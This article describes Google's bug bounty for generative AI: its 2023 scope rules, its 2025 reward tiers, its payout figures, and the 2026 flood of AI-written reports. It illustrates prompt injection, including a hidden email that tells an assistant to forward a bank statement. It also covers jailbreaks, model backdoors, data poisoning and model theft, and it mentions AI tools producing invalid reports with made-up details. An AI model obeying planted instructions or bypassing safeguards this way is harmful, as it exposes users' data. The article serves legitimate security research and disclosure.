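# Google's bug bounty for generative AI, from the 2023 extension to the AI Vulnerability Reward Program

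## The October 2023 extension and what it covered

Google's bug bounty for generative AI pays outside researchers who find certain flaws in the company's AI products and report them privately. It began on 26 October 2023, when Google extended its existing Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) to cover attacks specific to generative AI. Since 6 October 2025 these rewards have had their own program, the AI VRP. The 2023 rules defined which AI flaws counted as bugs and tied payment mostly to harm an attacker could do to someone else.

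### How the bounty worked before AI

Google has run the VRP continuously since November 2010. Under Google's general published rules, a researcher looks for flaws in the company's websites and apps, tests only against their own accounts, and sends in a short report with a demonstration. Engineers check the report, and a panel sets the reward at its discretion. Only the first person to report a previously unknown flaw gets paid, and anyone who publishes a flaw before Google has had reasonable notice will usually get nothing. Each report also needs a valid attack scenario explaining who could do what to whom. Most qualifying flaws are design or programming mistakes that expose or corrupt user data. In cross-site scripting, for instance, a faulty web page runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser, and a programmer can find and correct the mistake.

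Some harmful techniques involve no such mistake. Google's *Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse* (2018) formally invited reports of ways around the company's systems for preventing abuse, fraud and spam. Google had already been paying for some of these reports over the previous two years, and they now have their own rules, the Abuse VRP. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* gives the example of a social app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends use it. The feature is ordinary, but without a limit on the number of lookups, a spammer could use it to build a large database of users. It needs a safeguard, and removing such a feature would often be the wrong remedy. Google's *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers* (2020) reports that researchers had helped to identify more than 750 previously unknown risks of this kind by September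 2020.

The abuse program already had the principles that would later exclude most complaints about chatbots. Google paid for reports that led to changes in a product's code, but not for help removing individual pieces of abusive content. It also warned researchers that a report with no clear victim, where the attack affected only the attacker's own experience, would most likely be out of scope.

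Generative AI did not fit easily into either program. In *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, Google vice presidents Richardson and Hansen (2023) named unfair bias, model manipulation and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as concerns that differ from those of traditional digital security. Part of the difficulty is that a large language model, the type of system behind a chatbot, receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one run of words. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) illustrates this with a grammar checker for schools. A student adds to a sentence an order to ignore the previous instructions and just answer "correct", and the model does so because it cannot tell instructions from input. There is no faulty line of code to repair, and Fabian and Crisp concede that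 some attacks on AI systems "may not have simple fixes". A model can also give a bad answer when nobody has attacked it, and often the answer harms no one.

### Three attacks on one assistant

Suppose an AI assistant can read a person's mailbox, summarize messages and send replies. Its developer has told it to keep its instructions secret and to refuse to help with fraud.

In a direct prompt injection, the user tells the assistant to disregard the developer and print its instructions, and it does. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't interact with the assistant, but sends its user an email with white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant treats the hidden text as an instruction and forwards the statement. A jailbreak targets the safeguards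 on content. For example, a user asks for a convincing phishing email, is refused, then asks for the same text as a scene in a novel and gets it.

Direct injection and jailbreaking share many techniques, since the user writes the prompt in both. For a bounty, who is harmed matters more than the technique. Indirect injection has a victim who did nothing wrong and did not see the attack, while the other two take place in the attacker's own session and may harm no one.

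### From the White House pledge to the published criteria

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments on AI from seven companies, including Google. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The fourth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concerned flaws that outsiders find. Companies could comply by setting up bounties, contests or prizes for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or, as Google did, by including AI systems in their existing bug bounties.

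The company's AI Red Team, a group of employees who simulate attacks on Google's own systems, did the technical groundwork. Fabian and Crisp's report on the team's work appeared on 19 July, two days before the pledge, and SiliconANGLE's *How Google’s AI Red Team is shaping the future of cybersecurity* (2023) covered it the same day. Fabian and Crisp listed six types of attack that the team considered most relevant and realistic: prompt attacks, training data extraction, backdoors, adversarial examples, data poisoning and model exfiltration. These became the bounty's categories, with backdoors and data poisoning merged into one.

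Google presented the expanded bounty as part of its response to the fourth commitment in a progress paper, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*. The paper also mentioned a hackathon, held alongside the DEF CON hacker conference, at which 30 expert bug hunters tested Google's public AI products. Google (2023) then published the detailed criteria on its security blog on 26 October. In December, Google staff members Crisp and Keller (2023) restated the criteria in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, written for the trade site Dark Reading, and again described the expansion as part of carrying out the White House commitments.

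Google later scored 50% on third-party reporting in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), against an average of 34.4%. The paper divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on what each had itself made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 100% on third-party reporting, and eight companies scored zero. Google came third overall with 76.7%, behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

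Google scored 50% because Wang and colleagues split this commitment into two indicators, one for establishing bounties, contests or prizes and one for including AI systems in an existing bounty. They gave Google the second point but not the first because it "did not establish bounties but has an existing bug bounty that includes AI systems". The White House text joins the two options with "or", so a company that did either had met the commitment. The lost point therefore reflects how the graders divided the commitment more than any shortfall on Google's side. The evidence also stops nine months before Google opened its separate AI program.

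Neither indicator measures which flaws a bounty covers, and the commitment itself was loosely worded. A year after the pledge, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety efforts for AI Lab Watch, complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a bounty that left out many problems with models "arguably complies". The article cited the Google, Microsoft and Meta bounties as examples that met the wording but excluded jailbreaks and help with misuse. This criticism of the pledge seems fairer than the half mark given to Google.

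### What was in scope

Google set out its criteria in a table of attack scenarios, each marked as in scope or out of scope. The table's five main categories are summarized below.

| Attack | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections invisible to the victim that change the victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose output drives decisions directly affecting victims; extraction of a model's initial prompt if it contains sensitive information | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other bad content in one's own session |
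| Training data extraction | Reconstruction of training items that leak sensitive, non-public information | Reconstruction of public or nonsensitive information |
| Model manipulation | Backdoors in models that Google owns and operates, and poisoning of training data, where the output changes a victim's account or data | The same attacks without that effect |
| Adversarial perturbation | Inputs that reliably make a security control misclassify something, to an attacker's advantage | Wrong outputs with no compelling attack scenario or feasible path to harm |
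| Model theft | Extraction of the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact copies, and extraction from models that are not confidential |

Whether a prompt attack was in scope depended mainly on whether it affected a victim. If the hidden paragraph in the email made the mail assistant delete messages or change a setting, the report would be in scope. A user who talked the same assistant into printing its instructions would earn a reward only if those instructions held a secret, such as a password. The wording left a gap for injections that merely copied a victim's data to an attacker. Such an injection need not change the state of the account, so on a strict reading it matched neither of the injection scenarios unless the output was also used to make a decision about the victim. The report could still qualify under a general entry at the end of the table, which admitted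 any flaw that met the ordinary VRP standard for a valid security or abuse issue. That standard covers the confidentiality of user data.

Training data extraction was covered only if the extracted data was sensitive. Language models can memorize passages from their training text, and an attacker can sometimes get those passages back word for word. In its table heading, Google wrote that this is "also called membership inference", which is wrong. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular item was in the training set, usually with some uncertainty, while extraction recovers the item itself. Fabian and Crisp had the relation right in July, when they described an experiment that used membership inference as one step in extraction. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had a model generate a large amount of text, then used membership inference to pick out the pieces that had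 probably come from its training data. They recovered the names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of several people, even though the information had appeared only once in the training data.

The confusion could matter to a researcher. Showing that a person's record was in the training set, without recovering any of it, is membership inference in the proper sense. That can also be a privacy leak if the data set is, say, a list of patients. But the in-scope entry required reconstruction, so such a finding would probably not have qualified, despite the heading. Crisp and Keller repeated the phrase in December, and it also appears in the Abuse VRP rules.

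Model manipulation means changing a model so that it misbehaves in response to a trigger. An attacker with access to the model can plant a backdoor directly, for example by training an essay grader to give top marks to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". An attacker without access can try to poison its training data. Fabian and Crisp cite research suggesting that control of 0.01% of a data set may be enough. They imagine an attacker who buys expired web domains and fills them with praise of a politician so that a future model will describe that person favorably. Google's red team treated this as a realistic threat, but the bounty would not have paid for it because slanted answers about a politician do not alter anyone's account or data.

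An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an input that makes a model misread it. For example, faint noise added to a photograph of a dog can lead a classifier to label it a cat. Whether such an attack qualified depended partly on what the classifier was used for. In one of Fabian and Crisp's examples, an attacker alters a selfie so that a website identifies the attacker as a celebrity and puts the picture in its gallery, which is a prank. In another, the attacker gets forbidden images past a social network's safety filter. The filter is much closer to the security control that Google had in mind, but the researcher would also have had to show that the attack worked reliably.

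Model theft was the only category in which Google itself was the victim. To qualify, a researcher had to obtain the exact architecture of a confidential model or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. This excluded a method that the red team's report had listed under exfiltration, in which a competitor sends a service many queries and trains an imitation on the answers. The imitation would perform much like the original but have different weights. Bounty hunters also could not use the report's other method, phishing an engineer and copying the file, because the general VRP rules forbid phishing Google's employees.

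Across the categories, Google would not pay for flaws it already knew about, or for using an AI product to do something harmful that other tools already made possible, such as answering a dangerous question whose answer was already online. It also excluded copyright complaints. For these, as for jailbreaks and hallucinations, Google pointed people to the reporting channels inside its AI products. What the company calls content issues were therefore excluded from the start. That exclusion followed from the older rule about attacks that affect only the attacker, and it became a subject of dispute under the 2025 program.

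### What a report could earn

The October post contained no figures. Google wrote that rewards would depend on the severity of the attack and the type of target, and it linked to a reward table. Press reports gave a range, which Crouse (2023), in *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*, listed as $100 to $31,337. Crouse correctly presented this as the range of the Vulnerability Rewards Program, but readers of an article about AI bugs could easily mistake the upper figure for the reward for an AI bug.

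The AI criteria stood in the rules of the abuse program, and those rules had a lower ceiling. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set the reward by the impact of an attack and the probability that it would succeed:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
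| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit, no money |

The odd sums are a hacker joke, because 1337 and 31337 spell "leet" and "eleet", for "elite". Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and the number of users at risk. Probability was lower if the attacker first had to guess a victim's ID or needed existing access to the victim's device, or if the victim was likely to notice. Google set the $13,337 maximum in September 2020, raising it from $5,000.

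Google's staff sorted incoming reports into security vulnerabilities, significant abuse risks and non-issues. An ordinary security flaw in an AI product, such as cross-site scripting in a chatbot's web page, would presumably have gone to the main VRP, which paid higher rates. That program's current reward table doesn't show what it paid in 2023, because Google has since raised the amounts by up to five times, to a maximum of $151,515, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*. Google had also been announcing temporary percentage bonuses for chosen targets since June 2023, and from that September they applied to abuse reports as well as security reports, according to its *Bonus Awards Rules*.

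Crouse gave the comparable reward ranges as $200 to $20,000 for OpenAI and $2,000 to $15,000 for Microsoft. Google's top reward for an AI attack that counted as abuse was therefore somewhat below either rival's advertised maximum. However, the programs did not cover the same flaws. Transformer noted that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with the company's models.

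## The separate AI program of October 2025 and objections to its scope and pay

On 6 October 2025 Google moved AI reports from the Abuse VRP to their own program, the AI VRP. Google vice presidents Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) presented it in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* as a single set of rules and reward tables that would make clear which AI issues were in scope. Google had by then paid more than $430,000 for AI reports, and the new program drew on feedback from the researchers who had sent them. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google acknowledged that the earlier scope had not always been clear.

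Google also changed how it sets rewards. It previously paid either security or abuse rates for a report, depending on how staff had classified it. One panel now reviews all AI reports and "will issue the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables", according to a Google statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. For example, hidden text in an email could plant a false memory in a victim's assistant that later causes it to send private messages to the attacker. The panel could treat this as manipulation of the assistant's context, worth up to $5,000, or as exfiltration of sensitive data, worth $15,000, and the researcher would receive the higher amount.

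### Eight categories and three tiers

Google divides qualifying attacks into two security categories, S1 and S2, and six abuse categories, A1 to A6. The base rewards below are for flagship products, the most important of three tiers.

| Category | What the attack does | Flagship reward |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
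| S2: Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks a victim's sensitive information without the victim's approval | $15,000 |
| A1: Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web-page code on a Google-branded site, where other users see it without a "user-generated content" warning and could plausibly fall for it | Up to $5,000 |
| A2: Model theft | Extracts the complete, confidential parameters of a model | Up to $5,000 |
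| A3: Context manipulation | Lastingly alters the material that another user's AI works from | Up to $5,000 |
| A4: Access control bypass | Gets past access controls to data that is not security-sensitive | Less than $5,000 |
| A5: Unauthorized product usage | Turns on server-side features without authorization | Less than $5,000 |
| A6: Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops an AI service from working for other people | Less than $5,000 |

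The $5,000 figures come from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, and SecurityWeek reported the two larger sums. Google may still choose to reward a report that fits none of the eight categories if it describes a security or abuse issue in an AI system.

Rogue actions need not involve passwords or money. A report on the launch, heise online's *Google*, describes a doctored calendar entry that makes an assistant open smart shutters and switch lights on or off. This category overlaps with context manipulation, since a malicious calendar invitation can do both. The higher reward depends on a clear effect on the victim's security.

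The flagship tier covers the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier covers AI features in the less central Workspace applications, AI Studio (where developers try out Google's models) and the coding agent Jules. The third tier, "other", covers most remaining AI integrations. Chrome has its own reward categories for flaws in AI features under the separate Chrome VRP, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

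A rogue action or exfiltration of sensitive data in a standard product earns $15,000. The maximum for either attack is $10,000 in the "other" tier. Rewards for the abuse categories fall much faster from tier to tier. VPNHub's *google launches ai vulnerability reward program* lists the reward for cross-user denial of service in a standard product as $100.

### How a reward reaches $30,000

Google adjusts the base reward with the multipliers for report quality and novelty that it already used in its main VRP. The highest base reward is $20,000, and Google says the multipliers could bring a single reward to $30,000.

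If a researcher hides instructions in an email and gets Gemini to weaken the security of the recipient's Gmail account by changing a setting, that is a rogue action in a flagship product, with a base reward of $20,000. If the report is excellent and the attack is new enough to earn the full increase, the reward is $20,000 × 1.5 = $30,000. If Gemini only sent a private message to the attacker, the same factor would give $15,000 × 1.5 = $22,500. A well-written report of a familiar technique would earn less than the full increase. The researcher must also verify the finding personally and explain the threat in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

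### What changed from the 2023 criteria

The 2023 criteria grouped attacks mainly by technique. The 2025 categories group them by result, so a researcher can start from what happened to the victim and look up the reward. Injections that only copied a victim's data fell into a gap in the old wording, but under the new grouping they count as data exfiltration, the second-highest-paid category. Denial of service and unauthorized use of a product also have explicit entries.

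Training data extraction, data poisoning and adversarial perturbation no longer have their own categories, although the results of these older techniques could still qualify. If a poisoned model altered people's accounts, that would presumably count as a rogue action. An altered image that got past a safety filter is harder to categorize, and whoever reported it would probably have to rely on Google's discretion.

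Google concentrated the new program's rewards on attacks that take over an assistant or steal data through it. Rogue actions and data exfiltration in flagship products now earn more than $13,337, the maximum under the Abuse VRP. A serious case of context manipulation could in principle have earned that older maximum, but the new maximum for that category is $5,000 before multipliers.

That emphasis seems to have held through 2026. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster at that year's DEF CON 34, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo of Google gave rogue actions and sensitive data exfiltration caused by indirect prompt injection as examples of the program's focus. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated forum post that discusses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model, describes largely the same categories and the same $20,000 maximum base reward. Google did change other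 bounties that year, including Chrome's. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that Google had cut Chrome's rewards and then restored some of them.

### Google's case for excluding content issues

Jailbreaks, hallucinations and copyright complaints stayed out of scope. Google also excludes direct prompt injection and alignment issues, meaning cases where a model departs from its developers' intentions, possibly without being attacked. SecurityWeek's article lists "prompt injections" as excluded without distinguishing direct from indirect injection. This could mislead researchers, because the attacks that Google pays most for rely on indirect injection. A direct injection could presumably earn a reward too if the user used it to reach someone else's data.

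Google's main argument is that the VRP, which exists to encourage reports of security and abuse flaws and to pay for them promptly, is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". An engineer can often remove a faulty permission in a few days, but fixing harmful answers usually requires further training of the model, guided by patterns across many reports. Kotsovinos and Flynn describe this work as long-term and model-wide. They add that the safety teams need details such as the user's context and the model version, which the feedback function inside each product records automatically.

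The point about details is correct but does not justify the exclusion. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts, including staff at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text, and *FLARE-AI* cites Google's VRP as an example of the latter. Google's feedback function may well collect better data than its bounty form, but Google could add the missing fields to the form.

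Deciding what would count as one jailbreak is harder, and it matters because only the first report of a flaw earns a reward. A chatbot that writes a phishing email as a scene in a novel may also write one as a stage play or a translation exercise. Google would have to judge whether these were one flaw or several, and paying for each version would encourage people to produce them in bulk. OpenAI excludes disallowed content from its safety bounty on similar grounds, calling such problems "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", as quoted in the forum post.

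### The case for accepting more kinds of flaw

Longpre and colleagues want reporting systems to accept every kind of AI flaw and sort the reports afterward. They built a shared form, FLARE-AI, that does this. Reporters first answer a few classification questions, then see only the fields that apply, and can send the result to several organizations at once. One of the paper's authors works at Google, which collaborated on the system along with other developers.

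They base their case partly on how flaws are reported now. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed, and many jailbreaks end up on social media. Some flaws affect several companies' models, but a company that receives a report does not normally pass it on, so the finder has to notify each one separately, a problem that a feedback button inside Gemini does not solve.

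A bounty can also provide things that a content-reporting form may lack. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, Google's AI VRP and the bounties of OpenAI and Anthropic all had arrangements for public disclosure and for coordination with other organizations. OpenAI's separate form for reporting content had neither. Vulnerability disclosure programs can also offer researchers some safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, but someone whose findings are out of scope has less reason to feel covered by it.

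Many other AI vendors set similar limits on scope. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies. Of those 48, 90% included model extraction in scope and 71% included prompt injection, but only 27% included jailbreaks and 17% included hallucinations. They also examined 320 public incidents involving AI vendors and found that most concerned content safety.

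The figures suggest that bounties leave out much of the harm that the public notices, but they cannot show that content problems are more common or more serious than the flaws that bounties cover. The incidents came from a database to which journalists, users and researchers submit cases, and it covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation. A security flaw that a researcher reports privately and a company repairs may never appear there.

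None of this requires Google to pay for content reports. It could acknowledge them, extend legal protection to the people who send them, and share the ones that affect other companies. Google's arguments about prompt rewards and lasting fixes are not reasons to reject any of these steps.

The forum post goes further and argues that companies should pay for jailbreaks that yield dangerous information, such as help with making weapons, because a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt. It also asks companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports. It concedes that an internal study might find that safety bounties make a negligible difference.

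OpenAI and Anthropic have tried a limited version of this. The post describes an OpenAI bounty of $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biological safety questions. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new techniques that get detailed answers to a predetermined set of harmful biological questions. Fixed questions largely remove the problem of deciding what counts, because a method either gets the answers or fails. Both programs choose their participants and require them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's runs for only about three months, so they are closer to an organized test of one safeguard than to a standing bounty. Still, they weaken the claim that bounties do not suit content issues. Google's good reasons for not paying for every jailbreak do not rule out a small program for the most dangerous ones.

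### Is $30,000 enough?

Critics have complained that $30,000 is too little to compete with private sales of exploits. The complaint is difficult to test without a named critic or a quoted price for a flaw in Gemini.

Other AI companies' bounties are not a clear benchmark because they pay for different things. Google pays nothing for a jailbreak that gets past safeguards on biological weapons, while Anthropic's maximum for one exceeds Google's highest reward for any AI flaw. Google looks generous for attacks that hijack an AI agent. OpenAI's safety bounty covers such attacks, but it had paid for only six reports when the forum post appeared, and its average payout over the previous three months was $250, its minimum. With so few reports, that average may reflect which flaws people happened to find more than what OpenAI would pay for a serious one.

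Google's maximum reward for browser exploits is much higher. In 2026 it still offered up to $250,000 for a full-chain exploit in Chrome, a series of flaws that together defeat the browser's defenses, according to SecurityWeek. Part of the difference is probably due to how long an attack stays useful. A browser exploit can work until the victim installs an update, whereas Google can change an online assistant for everyone at once. A private buyer would therefore have less reason to pay a large sum for an attack on the assistant, which might stop working the next day.

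The complaint seems strongest for model theft. A researcher who extracted the complete parameters of a confidential Google model would fall into a category that pays up to $5,000, a third of the reward for leaking one user's sensitive data. A competitor or a hostile government would surely value the parameters far more. The listed sum gives researchers little incentive to look for such flaws, though the panel might find grounds for a larger award, for instance if the theft involved breaking into a server.

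Raising all rewards would be an expensive way to get more reports. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) compared the number of bugs that researchers submitted before and after a reward increase. It estimated an elasticity of 0.206, meaning that doubling rewards was associated with roughly 20% more bugs per month. If a program received 100 reports at $1,000 each, doubling the reward would bring about 120 reports and raise the cost from $100,000 to $240,000, or $7,000 for each additional report. The response was significantly stronger for high-value bugs, however, which favors raising the top rewards over raising all of them. Google largely took this approach in 2025, raising top rewards for rogue actions and data exfiltration but not for model theft.

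## What Google's annual reviews say was reported and paid

Google's AI rewards grew from about $55,000 in the bounty's first year to $890,000 in 2025. These figures come from the company's annual reviews of its bug bounties and from press coverage. The average in the table is the total paid divided by the number of reports received.

| Event or period | Reports | Paid | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
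| bugSWAT on language-model products, 2023 | 35 | Over $87,000 | About $2,500 |
| First year of AI bounties, from October 2023 | Over 150 | Over $55,000 | About $370 |
| AI bugSWAT in Tokyo, April 2025 | Over 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| All AI rewards in 2025, including Tokyo | No count given | $890,000 | Unknown |

A bugSWAT is an event where Google invites selected researchers to attack chosen products and pays them for what they find. Google reported on the 2023 event in its review of 2023. The first-year figures for the open bounty come from its review of 2024, the Tokyo figures from its review of 2025, and the 2025 total from heise online.

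Many reports earn nothing, so the averages are lower than the average reward for a paid report. In Google's open-source bounty, researchers submitted 192 reports in 2025 and Google paid for 62 of them, a total of just under $330,000 according to heise online. That is about $1,700 per report received but $5,300 per report rewarded. Google has given no comparable count of rewarded AI reports, but it wrote that one in six of the first-year reports, or about 25, led to "key improvements". If Google paid only for those, the average reward was about $2,200, close to the average at the 2023 event. The $370 average may therefore be low more because Google turned down many reports than because it paid little for good ones.

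AI accounted for about 5.2% of the $17.1 million that Google paid in bug bounties in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* lists over $3.7 million for Chrome, $3.5 million for cloud services and $2.9 million for Android and Google devices. Researchers earned more for AI flaws than for other kinds of abuse reports, which earned them $482,000. Even if Google paid the whole first-year sum for AI in 2024, it was only about 0.5% of that year's $11.8 million.

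### How much came from invitation-only events

The Tokyo event accounted for 45% of AI bounty payments in 2025. The share from all events was probably higher, because a bugSWAT in Mexico City that October also covered AI, alongside Android and Google Cloud. Researchers filed 107 reports there and earned $566,000, but Google did not say how much of this was for AI. Together, the 2023 and Tokyo events account for about $487,000 of the roughly $1.03 million in the table, or 47%.

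The cloud bounty depended on events to a similar degree. Google paid $1.6 million for 130 reports at a cloud bugSWAT in Sunnyvale, California, in June 2025, close to half of what it paid for cloud flaws that year. The average was about $12,300 per report, compared with about $2,000 across the 1,774 reports the cloud program processed in 2025. Higher averages at events are unsurprising, because Google invites researchers it already considers among its best. The $890,000 is therefore a poor guide to what the AI bounty finds without such events, or to what an uninvited researcher can expect to earn.

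### Totals that do not agree

Google's 2023 and 2024 reviews both describe the same 2023 bugSWAT event on language-model products, so adding their figures together would count it twice. The 2024 review gives no date for the event, but both reviews list 35 reports and more than $87,000 in rewards, and both name the same two write-ups by participants. The event's rewards cannot be part of the first-year total, because they exceed it.

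The total of more than $430,000 that Kotsovinos and Flynn reported at the launch of the AI VRP presents a larger conflict. The amounts for the first year and the Tokyo event alone add up to $455,000, and including the 2023 event brings the sum to $542,000.

The year-end figures widen the gap. According to heise online, the AI VRP had paid $390,000 since October, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* put the amount at $350,000. Both gave $890,000 as the AI total. If that total was all for 2025, Google paid $500,000 to $540,000 for AI reports that year before the new program opened. With the first-year total and the 2023 event added, it had paid about $640,000 to $680,000 by the launch. "Over $430,000" is true of such a sum but would be an odd way to describe it.

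Google may have used an old count, or left out AI flaws that its main VRP had paid for at security rates. Late payments could also explain part of the difference. Arghire's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* gave an early figure for Mexico City that was $108,000 below the one in Google's annual review, and even the later figure covered only payments "to date".

The $890,000 could also be a running total since 2023, though this seems unlikely. TechRadar's report allows this reading because it said the new program's payments brought total AI payouts to that figure, but heise online assigned the whole sum to 2025. If it is a running total, Google paid $500,000 to $540,000 in AI rewards before the new program launched, almost exactly the sum of the first-year total and the two events. That would leave almost nothing for ordinary AI reports between the end of the bounty's first year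 and October 2025. Under this reading, AI's share of Google's 2025 payouts would be about 4.4%.

Google's review refers readers to an extended version for the figures on each program, and the press figures presumably come from there, but the accounts still disagree on the totals. SecurityWeek assigned the entire $890,000 to the AI VRP, although that program existed for less than three months of 2025. For Tokyo, Google counted more than 70 reports "filed", while heise online and TechRadar both counted 70 "valid" ones. If Google rejected some of the filed reports, the average payment for a valid report was higher than the table suggests.

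### What the totals leave out

Payouts can rise because Google's AI products have more flaws, because more people are looking for them, or because Google pays more for each. All three probably contributed between 2023 and 2025, but the totals do not show how much each did, or how many flaws researchers missed.

Google's annual reviews also do not show how serious the AI flaws were. Google has given some indication of severity for Android, where submissions fell by 8% in 2024 while critical and high-severity flaws rose by 2%. For AI, the closest it came was saying that one in six reports led to key improvements. It did not define a key improvement, and its short review of 2025 has no such figure.

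The reviews also omit how long Google took to fix AI flaws and how often it wrongly rejected reports. A mistaken rejection lowers the payout and the average just as a correct one does. A count of appeals, or of rejected reports that Google later reopened, would help distinguish the two.

The AI total may also understate what Google pays for flaws in AI products. Google's Android program rewarded reports of weaknesses in the versions of Gemini that run on phones. Google's summary does not make clear whether the total includes these payments or Chrome's rewards for flaws in AI features.

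### The flood of AI-written reports in 2026

In 2026 the number of reports became a much less reliable sign of a bounty's success, because AI tools made reports very cheap to produce. If a program pays $500 for a valid report and only one in 50 AI-written reports is valid, the sender earns an average of $10 per report. That is profitable if each report costs a dollar to generate, but the company has to check all 50.

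Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for other organizations, received more than four times its usual number of submissions during three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false positives or low-quality AI findings. Google's browser team had similar trouble. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, its guidance for staff, describes AI-generated reports as "often nonsense" and warns that even the sound ones bury the vital information in AI-written text. It lists bogus references to other vulnerabilities as one warning sign.

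Google first tightened the rules of its open-source bounty, which covers code such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. In March, its engineers complained about reports that contained made-up explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs* that other reports identified real coding mistakes, but the code never ran or the mistakes hardly affected security.

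In its two most important groups of projects, Google began requiring stronger proof of memory corruption flaws, in which a program can be made to overwrite its own memory. Rudra (2026), in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, reports that researchers had to reproduce the flaw with an existing automated test or point to a fix that the project had already accepted. In April, Google stopped paying or publicly crediting researchers for flaws in the code of less important projects.

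Google next changed its Chrome and Android bug bounties. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), a notice from early May, describes the changes as a shift from volume to quality and real-world impact. Google cut Chrome's base reward for memory safety flaws to $500, with multipliers for flaws that an attacker could more easily reach and exploit. Some rewards fell to a tenth of their former size, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google wanted short reports with a working demonstration, reasoning that AI had made long write-ups effortless and that its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes.

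Google increased Android rewards for flaws that are harder to find with AI tools. It raised the top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack that takes lasting control of the Titan M security chip in Pixel phones without any action by the victim. It also began strongly encouraging researchers to propose a fix when reporting most Android flaws. Google expected its total payouts in 2026 to exceed the 2025 record despite the cuts to Chrome rewards. When it partly reversed those cuts in October, it quadrupled the base rewards for memory safety flaws, according to Kovacs. A $500 base reward would therefore become $2,000.

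The tighter open-source rules did not solve the problem of invalid reports. From 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the code of its open-source projects, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Markovic (2026) adds that the reports had overwhelmed both Google's engineers and the volunteers and staff who maintain the projects (*AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google calls the pause temporary and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. It still accepts reports of supply-chain flaws, meaning flaws in how the software is built and distributed, such as an exposed password that would let an attacker publish a malicious version.

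AI-written reports can be good. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bounty in February because of junk reports. But in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, writes that the project has received more and better reports since March. Good reports also take time to check, and the flaws they describe take time to fix. GrapheneOS, which develops a more secure version of Android, claims that flaws found by AI inside and outside Google have left the company "completely overwhelmed" and affected how it handles Android fixes. Google has not published repair times that would confirm or refute this.

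Google's own AI tools may also reduce what outsiders can earn. Keverenge reports that PageBreak, one of Google's AI agents, has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's web apps. A researcher who later finds one of these flaws would not receive a reward.

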